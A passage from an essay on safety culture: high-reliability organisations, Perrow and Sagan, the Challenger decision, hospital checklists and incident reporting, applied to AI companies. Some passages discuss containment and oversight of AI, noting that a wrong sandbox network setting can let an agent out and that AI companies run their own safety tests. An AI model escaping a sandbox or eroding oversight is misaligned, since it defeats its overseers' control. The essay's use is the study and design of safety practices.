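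A formal duty to speak up does not guarantee that people will, even in the Navy. In February 2001, the submarine USS Greeneville surfaced beneath a Japanese training ship and killed nine people. According to APSF (2003), a newsletter on patient safety in anaesthesia, the sonar operator and the flight control technician did not question their commanding officer, although their jobs required it. The newsletter describes a high-reliability culture that broke down within hours. Air traffic control may not be a perfect model either, since *High Reliability Organizations in a Changing World* (2024) reports a gap between theory and practice there.

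Hospitals offer a better test, because some adopted the principles deliberately and could compare their results before and after. Raymond Arnold, who helps run the forum LessWrong, looked for such evidence after reading a summary of Weick and Sutcliffe's book. The summary contained plenty of recommendations but didn't say that anyone had tried them and seen them work. In *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies* (2022), which he describes as rough notes, Arnold discusses a programme at Genesis Health System, which serves five hospitals in Iowa. Genesis claimed that serious safety events fell to zero over nine years. It counted an event as serious if a departure from the standard of care reached the patient and caused more than minor temporary harm.

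Arnold found the claim encouraging but hard to believe. The decline occurred in a single hospital system, so the programme's effect cannot be separated from the effects of everything else that changed in nine years. The count also depended on staff reporting unusual events and a risk specialist deciding which to refer for investigation. Genesis trained its staff to report but had no formal process for training physicians, who usually told a nurse about an event and left the nurse to file the report. A fall in reporting would have improved the figures as much as a fall in harm, although a seriously injured patient is harder to overlook than a near miss. Genesis's result is consistent with a large benefit but cannot establish its size.

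### Perrow's normal accidents and Sagan's nuclear weapons

Even a programme that worked might not prevent the worst accidents. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will eventually have serious accidents, however good their culture. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that nobody foresaw and operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, one failure leads to the next before anyone has time to intervene. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the way the system works, though they may be rare.

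Perrow's main example was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. A relief valve stuck open, and the control room's instruments gave confusing and partly contradictory readings. The operators had prepared for the faults they expected but not for this combination, and they misunderstood the state of the reactor. Perrow thought an extra safety device does not necessarily help, because it is another part that can interact with the rest. He also saw a contradiction in managing such systems, since complexity requires people on the spot to use their own judgement, while tight coupling requires strict central control.

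In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan documented a series of near misses in US nuclear forces, which had looked extremely reliable because there had never been an accidental nuclear war. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure climbing the fence and set off the sabotage alarm, which was meant to make the weapons safer. Because of a wiring fault at Volk Field in Wisconsin, the alarm triggered an order there for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway and stopped them. The intruder in Duluth was a bear. Sagan also argued that politics and institutional self-interest affect what organisations learn from such events, since a unit that wants to protect its reputation has reason to play them down.

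The aircraft carriers are a partial counterexample to Perrow's argument, because their crews combined strict discipline with local judgement by changing who was in charge as conditions changed. According to Psych Safety, Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld went further and argued that alert people can change the properties Perrow treated as given. In their view, such people understand more of a complex system and loosen tight coupling by interrupting a process before it finishes.

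The available records cannot settle the dispute, because Perrow did not claim that accidents would be frequent and the Berkeley researchers did not promise that they would never happen. An error rate of one in a million therefore does not refute Perrow. But the two theories lead to different advice. If the Berkeley group is right, a company should invest in the people who run a hazardous system. If Perrow is right, it should also make the system simpler and slower, and do without some systems altogether. An AI company could follow both by training staff to watch its agents closely and giving the agents less access to other systems.

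### How Challenger's engineers and managers followed the rules

Sagan's bear nearly caused a disaster within minutes, but the danger on the space shuttle built up over years of careful work. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Diane Vaughan traced it to the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. The designers had not expected hot gas to damage these rings, but engineers found erosion after an early flight. They documented it openly, tested how much damage a ring could take and concluded there was still a safe margin.

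More flights came back with eroded rings, and each safe return seemed to confirm the analysis. Damage that had first looked like a warning became an expected result and an accepted risk. Meanwhile, the launch schedule had slipped several times. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, say this pressure reversed the burden of proof. Engineers had once had to show that a flight was safe, but now anyone who wanted to stop one had to show that it was unsafe.

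On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued in an emergency teleconference with NASA against launching the next morning. The forecast was below freezing, and the cold might keep the rings from sealing. The engineers had good reason to worry but lacked the conclusive figures that NASA normally required in its reviews. NASA managers challenged their case, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the recommendation to wait. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

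The people who approved the launch were experienced, had gone through the required reviews and believed it was safe, so Vaughan rejected the explanation that managers had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. Stricter enforcement of the existing rules would not have changed their decision. Under those rules, Thiokol's engineers had to win the argument before the launch would be stopped, whereas even the youngest sailor on a carrier could stop operations first and defend his judgement afterwards.

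### Four mechanisms in AI companies

In September 2026, Barkett and colleagues argued that AI companies are susceptible to the same drift. They compared Challenger with Three Mile Island and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, and identified four mechanisms.

Production pressure makes safety work look like a delay. At AI companies, this pressure comes from commercial rivals and from competition between the United States and China. Barkett and colleagues think the burden of proof has shifted at these companies, as it did at NASA. False assurance from prior success means taking the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. Each model a company releases without a catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next one, even though the next one is more capable.

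Structural secrecy, Vaughan's term, occurs when dividing work among teams keeps a warning from the people who could act on it, even if nobody hides anything. A safety team may record a serious finding without having the power to change a release. The fourth mechanism is the erosion of independent oversight. Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis that the US aviation regulator was supposed to oversee, and the regulator's managers overruled objections from their own engineers. AI companies similarly define, run and enforce many of the tests that are meant to restrain them.

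This is an argument from analogy, as Barkett and colleagues acknowledge. They picked disasters with unusually full records, which can show how the four mechanisms work but not how often they lead to disaster. Their sample leaves out companies that faced the same pressures without an accident, much as the Berkeley studies leave out failures. Safety researchers have resigned from AI companies, and the companies have revised their safety policies, but both could also happen at organisations that were learning under difficult conditions.

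The analogy also has weak points. An engineer can measure the erosion on an O-ring, but it is often unclear whether a model's odd behaviour is an anomaly at all. AI companies are also more aware of the danger than NASA was, since they employ large safety teams and publish research on the risks. Barkett and colleagues doubt that awareness is enough, and propose testing this by examining successive versions of the companies' safety policies. Changes to the policies should follow new safety findings if the companies are learning, but follow competitors' moves and become more permissive if standards are eroding.

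Their remedies would restore the original burden of proof. A company would have to provide fresh evidence of safety for every new generation of models and before each stage of a release. People outside the management chain responsible for shipping a product would have the power to halt it, and managers would have to answer safety objections in writing.

### Aircraft carriers and AI companies

An AI company could adopt a sailor's right to stop operations tomorrow, but the conditions in which it would apply are very different.

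| Condition | Aircraft carrier | AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Launches and lands aircraft thousands of times per deployment | Trains and tests models that may have no close precedent |
| Technology | Changes a procedure once a unit has shown an improvement in the field | Changes models and training methods within months |
| Feedback | Can lose an aircraft within seconds of a wrong setting | May discover a harmful behaviour weeks later, or never |
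| Trial and error | Avoids it where the first error could be the last | Depends on it for research |
| Preparation | Practises for weeks before deployment | Often meets a new ability for the first time in training or testing |

The contrast in technology is smaller over a longer period, because high-reliability organisations have also had to adopt new equipment. In the 1930s, air traffic controllers tracked planes by pushing boat-shaped weights across maps. After 1946, carriers replaced their straight decks with angled ones and their propeller aircraft with jets. Crews had no manual for combining the new equipment with existing routines, and learning to do it at sea took years. When the Soviet navy was preparing its own large carrier, Rochlin and colleagues expected it to need several training cycles of two or three years each, and to lose lives in the process unless it was remarkably lucky.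 Roberts also emphasises that all three of the original organisations took many years to reach the performance the team observed. An AI company that replaces its models every few months has no comparable period in which to settle its routines.

Arnold considered feedback the main obstacle. Carriers, power plants and hospitals repeatedly aim for roughly the same result, and mistakes usually show quickly. He thought AI companies could still track their failures, audit their practices and avoid oversimplifying. He was less sure about deference to expertise, because the person best at designing a model may not habitually think about how it could go wrong. He suggested studying how engineers develop new aircraft, because that seemed to him closer to AI research than flying them.

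In a 2023 follow-up, Arnold discussed why pausing work is difficult. Employees who have nothing to do during a pause may fear for their jobs and press managers to resume. Researchers who disagree with the pause can leave and continue the work at another company. A sailor who suspends flights faces neither problem, because the ship still needs its crew and flights will resume when the danger has passed. Arnold then spent a couple of months trying to understand why safety-minded staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind did not emphasise high reliability more, but his efforts petered out.

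One reader of the follow-up proposed a closer parallel in companies that develop computer chips or self-driving cars. They also build something new each time, and a serious bug can cost them billions of dollars. Many have a separate team, often larger than the design team, to find as many important faults as possible. A company might at first run its self-driving cars only in certain areas and weather, then widen those limits as evidence accumulates. The reader gave no accident figures, but this model does not depend on repeating the same operation thousands of times.

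Some work at AI companies is repetitive enough for flight-deck checks to apply directly. Staff repeatedly set up sandboxes to test different models, and a wrong network setting can let an agent out. Two people in different places could confirm the settings before each run, as with the arresting cables. Anyone watching could be allowed to suspend the test and explain why later. Staff could do these checks without first understanding the model, but the checks would do little to help a researcher decide whether an unfamiliar behaviour is dangerous.

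## Do checklists and other shared routines make work safer?

In a shared routine, everyone does a task the same way and somebody checks that they have. For example, two people might confirm a sandbox's network settings before each run. Hospitals have tried two famous routines, one for inserting catheters and one for surgery. The first large study of each reported a big improvement, and hospitals in other countries adopted the routines. Later studies gave less consistent results, partly because researchers measured the effects differently and partly because staff carried out the routines differently.

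### Five steps against catheter infections

Doctors use a central venous catheter, a narrow tube that ends in a large vein near the heart, to give drugs and fluids to very sick patients. It can also let bacteria into the blood. Pronovost, Needham and colleagues (2006), in *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU*, put the toll in American intensive care units at an estimated 80,000 infections and up to 28,000 deaths a year. They studied the Keystone project in Michigan, which asked doctors to follow five steps that the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention already recommended:

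1. Wash your hands.
2. Use full sterile barriers, such as a gown and drapes, while inserting the catheter.
3. Clean the patient's skin with chlorhexidine, an antiseptic.
4. Avoid the vein in the groin if possible.
5. Remove any catheter the patient no longer needs.

The steps required no expensive technology or extra staff, and the project made them harder to skip. Each unit kept the supplies together in a cart, and staff discussed on daily rounds whether a catheter could come out. A nurse watched each insertion with a checklist and, except in an emergency, stopped any doctor who missed a step. *Explaining Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Bosk and colleagues, 2011) describes this as a radical departure, because doctors were not used to supervision by a lower-status profession. Amalberti and colleagues had argued that very safe work requires professionals to give up discretion, and here doctors gave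 it up for a single procedure.

Better supplies were part of the change. When the project began, only 13 of the 67 hospitals included chlorhexidine in their catheter kits. The researchers wrote to the chief executives asking them to stock it, and six weeks later 43 hospitals had it in their catheter carts.

The study covered 103 intensive care units and 375,757 catheter-days (a catheter-day is one patient with a catheter for one day). The mean rate fell from 7.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days before the project to 2.3 in the first three months after units introduced the steps, and to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. The median fell from 2.7 to zero, so at least half the units were reporting no infections in a given quarter. After adjusting for hospital size and type, Pronovost and colleagues estimated that the final rate was 66% lower than at the start. The 95% confidence interval, roughly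 the range of values compatible with the data, ran from 50% to 77%.

These are large effects, but the study had no comparison group. The researchers could not assign units at random because every team wanted to take part and choose its own starting date. They had no data from before the project for 48 of the 103 units, although the fall was at least as large in the units with complete records. They did not measure how often doctors followed the five steps because they lacked the resources to observe insertions. The units were also introducing a daily goals sheet, a programme to improve safety culture and measures against pneumonia, so the study cannot isolate the effect of the checklist. However, infection-control staff from outside the units counted the infections, which made biased counting less likely. The rates also stayed low for another 18 months, as Pronovost, Goeschel and Colantuoni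 (2010) found in *Sustaining reductions in catheter related bloodstream infections in Michigan intensive care units*.

### Matching Michigan

England's NHS then tried to repeat this success with a programme called Matching Michigan, which ran from April 2009 to March 2011. More than 200 intensive care units joined, in four groups at different times. Adult units in the first group started with a mean of 3.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days. By the end, the mean across all adult units was 1.48, which matched Michigan's result.

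The staggered start made it possible to examine whether the programme caused the improvement. Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues (2013), in *Explaining Matching Michigan*, report that each new group joined with an infection rate about as low as the previous group had reached after its training. Units still waiting to join were improving as fast as those already taking part. Infections acquired outside intensive care, which the programme did not target, were falling at the same rate.

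The government had been pressing English hospitals to control infections for years. The health department had made the main catheter practices official policy in 2007, two years before the programme began, and England's starting infection rate was already less than half of Michigan's. Some of the apparent improvement may also have come from changes in counting. *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England*, a later report on national surveillance, notes that units varied substantially in how they detected, diagnosed and reported these infections.

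### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose two groups of hospitals both have infection rates that are falling by 3 per 1,000 catheter-days every year. Group A introduces a checklist at the start of the third year, and Group B does not. All of these numbers are invented:

| Year | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 13 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 (Group A uses the checklist) | 6 | 7 |

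A before-and-after study of Group A compares the second year with the third. The rate fell from 10 to 6 infections per 1,000 catheter-days, and the study attributes the whole 40% reduction to the checklist. But Group B's rate fell from 10 to 7 without a checklist, so Group A's would probably have fallen to 7 anyway. The checklist therefore accounts for a reduction of 1 infection per 1,000 catheter-days, or about 14% of the expected rate. The study overstates the number of infections prevented fourfold.

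The correction works only if Group B shows what would have happened in Group A without the checklist. Suppose Group B's doctors had heard about the checklist and begun to copy it, and the group's rate would otherwise have been 8. The checklist's true effect in Group A would then be 2, twice what the comparison suggests. Something similar may have happened in England, where units waiting to join could learn about the methods in advance. Dixon-Woods and colleagues therefore accept that the evaluation may have underestimated the programme's effect.

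Infection rates in Michigan may have been falling anyway, although Pronovost and colleagues pointed out that nobody had observed similarly large falls outside the state. Later research with comparison groups suggests that at least part of the effect was real. One analysis, summarised in *Explaining Matching Michigan*, found that deaths in hospital fell more in 95 Keystone hospitals than in 364 others in the region, but the fall in deaths within 30 days did not differ significantly between the two groups. In a randomised trial elsewhere, hospitals that used the programme reduced infections faster than the general trend.

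### Three studies of the surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items. The team pauses before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating theatre to confirm details such as the patient's identity, the site of the operation and the count of instruments. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, tested the checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries. They compared patients before and after its introduction and found that the death rate fell by almost half.

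A much larger test soon followed in Ontario, which required its hospitals to report publicly, from July 2010, how often they used a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three months before each of 101 hospitals adopted a checklist with three months afterwards.

*Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015) reports a randomised trial in two Norwegian hospitals. Five surgical specialties started using the checklist one after another, in random order. In this stepped-wedge design, the specialties still waiting to start serve as the comparison group, so researchers can distinguish the checklist's effect from a trend common to all five.

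| Study | Operations without and with the checklist | Deaths | Complications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues | 3,733 and 3,955 | 1.5% to 0.8% | 11.0% to 7.0% |
| Urbach and colleagues | 109,341 and 106,370 | 0.71% (interval 0.66 to 0.76) to 0.65% (0.60 to 0.70) | 3.86% (3.76 to 3.96) to 3.82% (3.71 to 3.92) |
| Haugen and colleagues | 2,212 and 2,263 | 1.6% to 1.0%, not significant | 19.9% to 11.5%, a fall of 8.4 percentage points (6.3 to 10.5) |

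A rough calculation from the rates published in Haynes and colleagues' study puts the fall in the death rate between 0.2 and 1.2 percentage points. The true uncertainty is greater because the calculation treats every patient as independent, but patients at the same hospital share staff and equipment.

The Ontario result is compatible with a modest benefit from checklists. Urbach and colleagues estimated that the odds of death fell by 9%, with an interval from a 20% fall to a 3% rise, which rules out anything like the halving seen in the eight hospitals. If the whole difference of 0.06 percentage points were real, it would mean about 64 fewer deaths in three months.

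Differences in patients' risk explain little of the disagreement. Ontario's patients were at lower risk overall, because 61% of the operations were day cases and a fifth were on the eye. But among those who stayed in hospital, the death rate before the checklist was 1.71%, close to the starting rate in the eight hospitals, and it fell only to 1.58%, which could have been chance. The lack of a comparison group does not explain the disagreement either, because surgical results tend to improve over time, which would have made the checklist look more effective than it was. The figures for complications are less reliable, since they came from administrative records, which can miss complications.

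The Norwegian trial has the best design of the three and is good evidence that a surgical checklist can prevent complications. However, it covered only five specialties in two hospitals, and staff knew they were taking part. Researchers also introduced the checklist with care, whereas Ontario's result comes from a government wanting one used everywhere.

### Ticking the boxes

Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher at Harvard who wrote an editorial to accompany the study, doubted such figures, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. Most of the hospitals offered some training or education, but the province did not require teams to train together before reporting began. Someone, often a nurse, recorded whether the team had completed the checklist, and could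 mark it complete even if nobody had listened to the items being read aloud.

Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where staff completed the whole checklist in only 39% of operations after it became compulsory. Compared with the period before, the odds of death were 77% lower when staff completed it, about the same when they completed part of it, and 57% higher when they did not use it at all. These figures probably overstate the checklist's benefit, because staff are more likely to skip it in an emergency, when the patient is more likely to die anyway.

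Teams may not need to follow every item on a checklist either. Patient Safety Solutions' *What’s New in the Patient Safety World* notes that patients in the eight hospitals did better despite incomplete compliance. This led to a debate about whether the list itself had helped or whether introducing it had changed how people worked together.

### What else happened in Michigan

*Explaining Michigan* takes the second view. Dixon-Woods and colleagues compare people who copy only the checklist to the islanders in a story told by the physicist Richard Feynman. After the war, the islanders built runways and a wooden control tower in the hope that cargo planes would return. The paper argues that Michigan's results depended on social pressures that the project's original plan had described only in part.

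The first pressure came from peers. Staff from the participating units joined conference calls, weekly at first and later monthly, and up to 500 people attended workshops every six months. The project's leaders gradually handed most of the agenda over to the units, whose staff told one another how they dealt with problems such as colleagues who ignored the rules. Many intensive care doctors had regarded catheter infections as unavoidable, which became harder to believe once a similar hospital nearby reported none.

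Shared data added to the pressure. Each unit received its number of infections every month and its infection rate every quarter. It could compare its rate with other units' anonymous figures, but the leaders kept the rates from the public. Many units pinned their results to a noticeboard or kept a count of weeks without an infection.

The checklist also changed who could give orders. Nurses feared that doctors would snap at them if they interrupted, so the project's leaders encouraged senior doctors to ask nurses to challenge them. They also told nurses to call the project team if a doctor refused to stop. No nurse called for help, but some found that threatening to call was enough. Several doctors called to complain that the project was stirring up a revolution among the nurses.

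The project's leaders let each unit write its own checklist as long as it kept the essential steps, but they were strict about data. If a unit failed to send in its data, they contacted the hospital's chief executive, and if that did not work, they asked the unit to leave the project, though no unit left.

This account is plausible, but Dixon-Woods and colleagues reconstructed it after the project had ended, using project documents and conversations with two of the project's leaders, who also co-wrote the paper. No independent observer spent time in the units during the project, so nobody can check which of these pressures mattered most.

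### Inside the English units

For *Explaining Matching Michigan*, researchers spent about 910 hours observing 19 intensive care units in England, 17 of which were in the programme, and interviewed 98 members of staff. Staff in one unit said the programme had transformed their work, and staff in five said it had strengthened what they were already doing. In the other eleven programme units, staff attributed little to it beyond a new system for collecting data.

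The programme intended staff to use a checklist while inserting catheters, but only two of the 17 units consistently did so. Staff at more than half the units did not realise they were meant to use it during the insertion. One junior doctor described inserting catheters with only gloves for protection, because the consultant in charge did it that way and would make life miserable for anyone who objected.

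The programme lacked much of what *Explaining Michigan* had emphasised. Participants met for two training events but rarely afterwards, and the organisers dropped the conference calls because so few people joined. Many doctors saw the programme as another government order, and some suspected that officials would use the data against them. In one unit, someone crossed out "Matching Michigan" on a file and wrote "Exceeding Michigan". A senior nurse elsewhere said that emails from hospital executives demanding missing data had reduced the work to ticking boxes.

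The unit that changed most had tried before and failed. Its staff were shocked to discover how high their infection rate was, and a young consultant used the programme to overhaul how they worked. At first he made sure that a senior nurse observed each insertion, because senior nurses would feel confident enough to interrupt. He and the other consultants had nurses observe them too, so that junior doctors could see the rule applied to everyone. The unit's infection rate fell to zero.

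These findings fit the theory that peers, data and authority make a checklist work, but they also show the theory's limits. Most of the English units followed the main infection-control practices well, and many had very low infection rates without Michigan's network or much use of a checklist. They had achieved this through years of other campaigns. Doctors can evidently learn the same good habits in other ways, and a checklist adds little once they have them.

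### Introducing a routine to a team of experts

A team that wants to introduce a routine should therefore first find out what its members already do. Most catheter kits in Michigan's hospitals lacked chlorhexidine, which was an obvious gap. Many English doctors, however, believed they had already solved the problem and felt slighted by the programme. Software engineers whose colleagues already review their code would probably react similarly to a new form that asked for the same check.

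Experts will also judge a list by its weakest item. Some English doctors objected to the recommendation to wear hats and masks because they thought the evidence for it was poor, and their irritation made them more resistant. AI teams have few precautions backed by evidence as strong as that for chlorhexidine. They would do better to start with a step obviously connected to an accident, such as confirming that a sandbox has no route to the internet, and to leave difficult judgements off the list. Team members can then adapt the wording and layout to their own work, as the Michigan units did.

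Whoever does the checking needs the power to stop the work, and proof that senior colleagues will not overrule them. The English consultant gave that proof by going through the check himself. In an AI team, the most senior researcher could be among the first to have a junior colleague check their run and delay it if necessary.

An order from above can help or do harm. Staff in the five English units that built on earlier improvements welcomed a national programme because it helped them get money and persuade reluctant colleagues. Elsewhere, the same programme produced little besides figures for executives. The result depended mostly on whether respected senior doctors and nurses in the unit believed in the work and agreed on it. A company can require a routine everywhere, but without similar support from respected senior people in each team, it can expect staff to do little more than sign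 the forms.

Finally, the team has to find out whether the routine works. Someone outside the team should count errors, starting before the team introduces the check. If several teams will adopt the routine, the company can draw lots to decide which goes first, as the Norwegian hospitals did, and use those still waiting as a comparison. Serious accidents will be too rare to show whether the routine works, given that data from more than 200,000 operations in Ontario did not settle whether the checklist had a modest effect on deaths. Wrong settings that somebody catches in time are more common, but a rise in their number could mean people are making more mistakes or checking more carefully. To tell the two apart, the company could occasionally plant a harmless wrong setting and see whether the second person notices it.

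## Why do people report incidents or stay silent?

In the early 1990s, near the start of her career as an organisational researcher, Amy Edmondson joined a Harvard team studying drug errors in hospitals. She expected well-led units to make fewer errors, but found that they recorded more. In Behavioral Scientist's *The Intelligent Failure that Led to the Discovery of Psychological Safety*, she recalls wondering how to admit to the doctors leading the study that she had been so wrong.

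### More errors in the better units

Edmondson's study, published in 1996, compared eight units in two urban teaching hospitals. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* summarises her method. Over six months, trained investigators looked for drug errors by reading patients' charts, visiting the units every day and collecting confidential written reports. They found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per 1,000 patient-days, depending on the unit. Meanwhile, Edmondson sent a survey about the units to 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists, and 159 replied.

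Error rates were higher in units where staff rated their nurse manager's coaching more highly (a correlation of 0.74, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one). They were also higher where staff rated their unit's performance more highly (0.76). Both correlations became slightly stronger when Edmondson adjusted for the severity of patients' illness, so sicker patients did not explain the pattern.

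She concluded that the number of errors on record depends on both how many errors people make and how willing they are to report them. Comparing how investigators learned of the errors gave her some support. Among errors they knew about only because someone had volunteered the information, the correlation with coaching was 0.79. Among errors that also showed up in the charts, it was 0.31, which could easily be chance. If the better-led units had been more careless, the charts should have shown that too. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error data nor the survey, observed the units and ranked them by how openly staff discussed mistakes. His ranking closely matched the error rates, with one unit out of place.

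With only eight units, even the gap between 0.79 and 0.31 could be due to chance. Edmondson also acknowledged that she could not separate the errors people made from the errors investigators detected. Her study therefore cannot show whether open units are safer, but it is a good reason to distrust a low error count.

According to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001), managers in the punitive units tended to wear business suits, and one nurse who had made a mistake said she "was made to feel like a two-year-old". In the more open units, managers often wore scrubs and talked about their own mistakes. Because wards in the same hospital differed so much, Edmondson attributes the effect to small groups of roughly four to 20 people and their immediate managers. Reporting could likewise vary widely between teams at an AI company, even under a single policy.

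### Why the safer team can file more reports

Suppose team A has 10 incidents in a year and reports 80% of them, while team B has 20 and reports 20%. The following year, team B gets a better manager, has fewer incidents and reports more of them. All the numbers are invented:

| Team | Incidents | Share reported | Reports filed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 80% | 8 |
| B | 20 | 20% | 4 |
| B, a year later | 15 | 60% | 9 |

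A manager who ranks the teams by number of reports in the first year will think team B is twice as safe, although it has twice as many incidents. If bonuses depend on the ranking, the easiest way for team A to catch up is to stop reporting. Team B's new manager will look like a failure because reports more than doubled, even though incidents fell by a quarter.

Treating the team with the most reports as the safest would also be a mistake. A third team with 40 incidents could report half of them, file more reports than either of the others, and still be the most dangerous of the three. To interpret a count, a manager needs a separate estimate of how many incidents there were, like the one Edmondson's investigators got from the charts. An AI company could have someone outside the team search a random sample of logs for incidents and check how many had been reported.

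### Psychological safety in a furniture company

Edmondson's next study, *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), examined the openness itself at an office furniture manufacturer with about 5,000 employees. She surveyed 427 members of 51 teams in sales, manufacturing, product development and other departments. To measure psychological safety, she asked whether they agreed with statements such as "It is safe to take a risk on this team". She also asked about learning behaviour, which includes seeking feedback, asking for help and talking about errors. Managers who received each team's work rated it separately.

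Psychological safety had a correlation of 0.80 with learning behaviour when team members rated both. That figure is probably too high, because someone who likes her team may rate it well on everything. Psychological safety had a correlation of 0.60 with the outside managers' ratings of learning behaviour and 0.47 with their ratings of performance, so it could account for about 22% of the variance between teams in the performance ratings. It no longer predicted performance once Edmondson controlled for learning behaviour, which fits her theory that feeling safe helps a team perform only by encouraging learning behaviour.

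According to the interviews, members of one product development team consulted more than a hundred customers and adjusted their project's goal as a result. On another team, one member thought an assignment from management did nothing for customers, but some colleagues did not want to question it because they "were worried about getting their hands slapped". Teams tended to feel safer when their leader coached them and they had enough information and resources.

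Edmondson surveyed one company at one time, so she could not rule out that success makes people feel safe, rather than feeling safe making them succeed. The study is decent evidence that people who feel safe talk more about errors, but because she did not count incidents, it is not direct evidence about accidents.

*Making it safe*, a survey of 23 neonatal intensive care units, found that staff in higher-status professions felt safer speaking up. The size of the difference depended on whether leaders invited and appreciated other people's contributions. The people with the most to report may therefore be the least inclined to speak. A good team leader can reduce that reluctance, but can't promise that a regulator, a court or the head of the company will be as understanding.

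### How American aviation collects its mistakes

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 struck a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport, near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) explains that this airline told its own pilots about the near miss, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines.

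The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975. It decided that people would report more freely to an organisation that could not punish them, and asked the space agency NASA to receive the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976 and works like this:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic, flight attendant or anyone else sends NASA a report of something that went wrong or could have. Nobody has to report.
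2. Two analysts read the report within five working days. NASA employs experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics for this. If the report concerns a crime, they pass it to the Department of Justice and the FAA. If it concerns an accident, they pass it to the accident investigators and the FAA. In both cases they leave the names in.
3. In all other cases, the analysts remove everything that could identify the people involved. They may telephone the reporter first to clarify details. NASA then returns the strip of the form that carries the reporter's name, stamped with the date, and destroys the original report.
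4. If the analysts spot a hazard, they send an alert to an organisation that can deal with it, such as an airport or an FAA office. NASA cannot order anyone to fix anything.
5. NASA adds selected reports, without names, to a public database and prints extracts in a monthly newsletter.

The stamped strip is valuable to a pilot who has broken a rule. The FAA does not use the reports as evidence against anyone, except where they concern crimes or accidents, but it may hear of the violation in some other way. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out what happens then. The FAA can still find that the pilot broke the rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions:

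- She broke the rule inadvertently.
- The case involves no crime or accident and does not reveal that she is unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found her in violation of the rules in the previous five years.
- She can prove that she reported the incident to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of when she knew or should have known about it.

This is much less than the amnesty that Reason thought staff would not believe, but it still gives a pilot who has made an honest mistake a selfish reason to report it quickly, before she knows whether anyone noticed. Pilots also have reason to trust the promise of confidentiality, since the FAA states that nobody has breached it in the decades NASA has run the system.

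### Has the system made flying safer?

NASA has received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, roughly one for every 280 reports. Some alerts led to small, traceable repairs, and NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* gives examples from 2023. Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X so that crews would not mistake a closed area for a taxiway, and an FAA office found that two of its charts showed different directions for the same holding pattern. NASA also says it contributed to larger reforms, including the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from non-essential talk and tasks during critical parts of a flight.

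These examples are good evidence that the system finds hazards and gets some of them fixed, but there is no comparable evidence that it prevents accidents. Aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same fifty years, and no similar group of American airlines went without the system to compare with. NASA itself calls the number of accidents prevented "unknowable".

The number of reports also can't show on its own whether a safety culture is healthy. According to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*, NASA welcomed a 52% rise in reports between 2020 and 2023 as a sign of a healthy safety culture. But airlines flew far less in 2020 because of the pandemic. NASA counted 107,879 reports in 2019, 65,656 in 2020 and 106,087 in 2023, so the rise only brought reporting back to about its 2019 level. Most of it probably came from the return of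 flights.

### Why hospitals got less from reporting

Hospitals across the United States adopted incident reporting, an idea borrowed from aviation and nuclear power, after the Institute of Medicine published *To Err Is Human*, a report on deaths from medical error, in 1999. Their reporting systems missed most of the harm. Researchers discovered this by reading patients' records for signs of harm and then looking for matching incident reports. *Sensitivity of Routine System for Reporting Patient Safety Incidents in an NHS Hospital* (Sari, Sheldon and colleagues, 2007) reports such a check of 1,006 admissions to an English hospital. An incident had harmed the patient in 110 of them, and the reporting system had picked up six of those.

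A larger American review reached a similar conclusion. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (US health department's inspector general, 2012) found that staff had reported about 14% of the harmful events suffered by a sample of Medicare patients. Fear was only part of the reason, since the hospitals said that staff had not thought of 62% of the events as something to report. A nurse may see a bad drug reaction as an ordinary complication, much as a researcher may see an odd line in a model's summary as a quirk.

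Doctors report especially few incidents, and nurses file most of the reports. In Anderson and colleagues' survey of surgeons and trainees at one American hospital, only 13 of the 37 who answered had filed a report in the past year. In aviation, most reports come from the people in command. Pilots sent 69% of the reports NASA received in February 2026. A prompt report can save a pilot's licence, and surgeons have no comparable incentive to report.

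### What surgeons and cancer staff are afraid of

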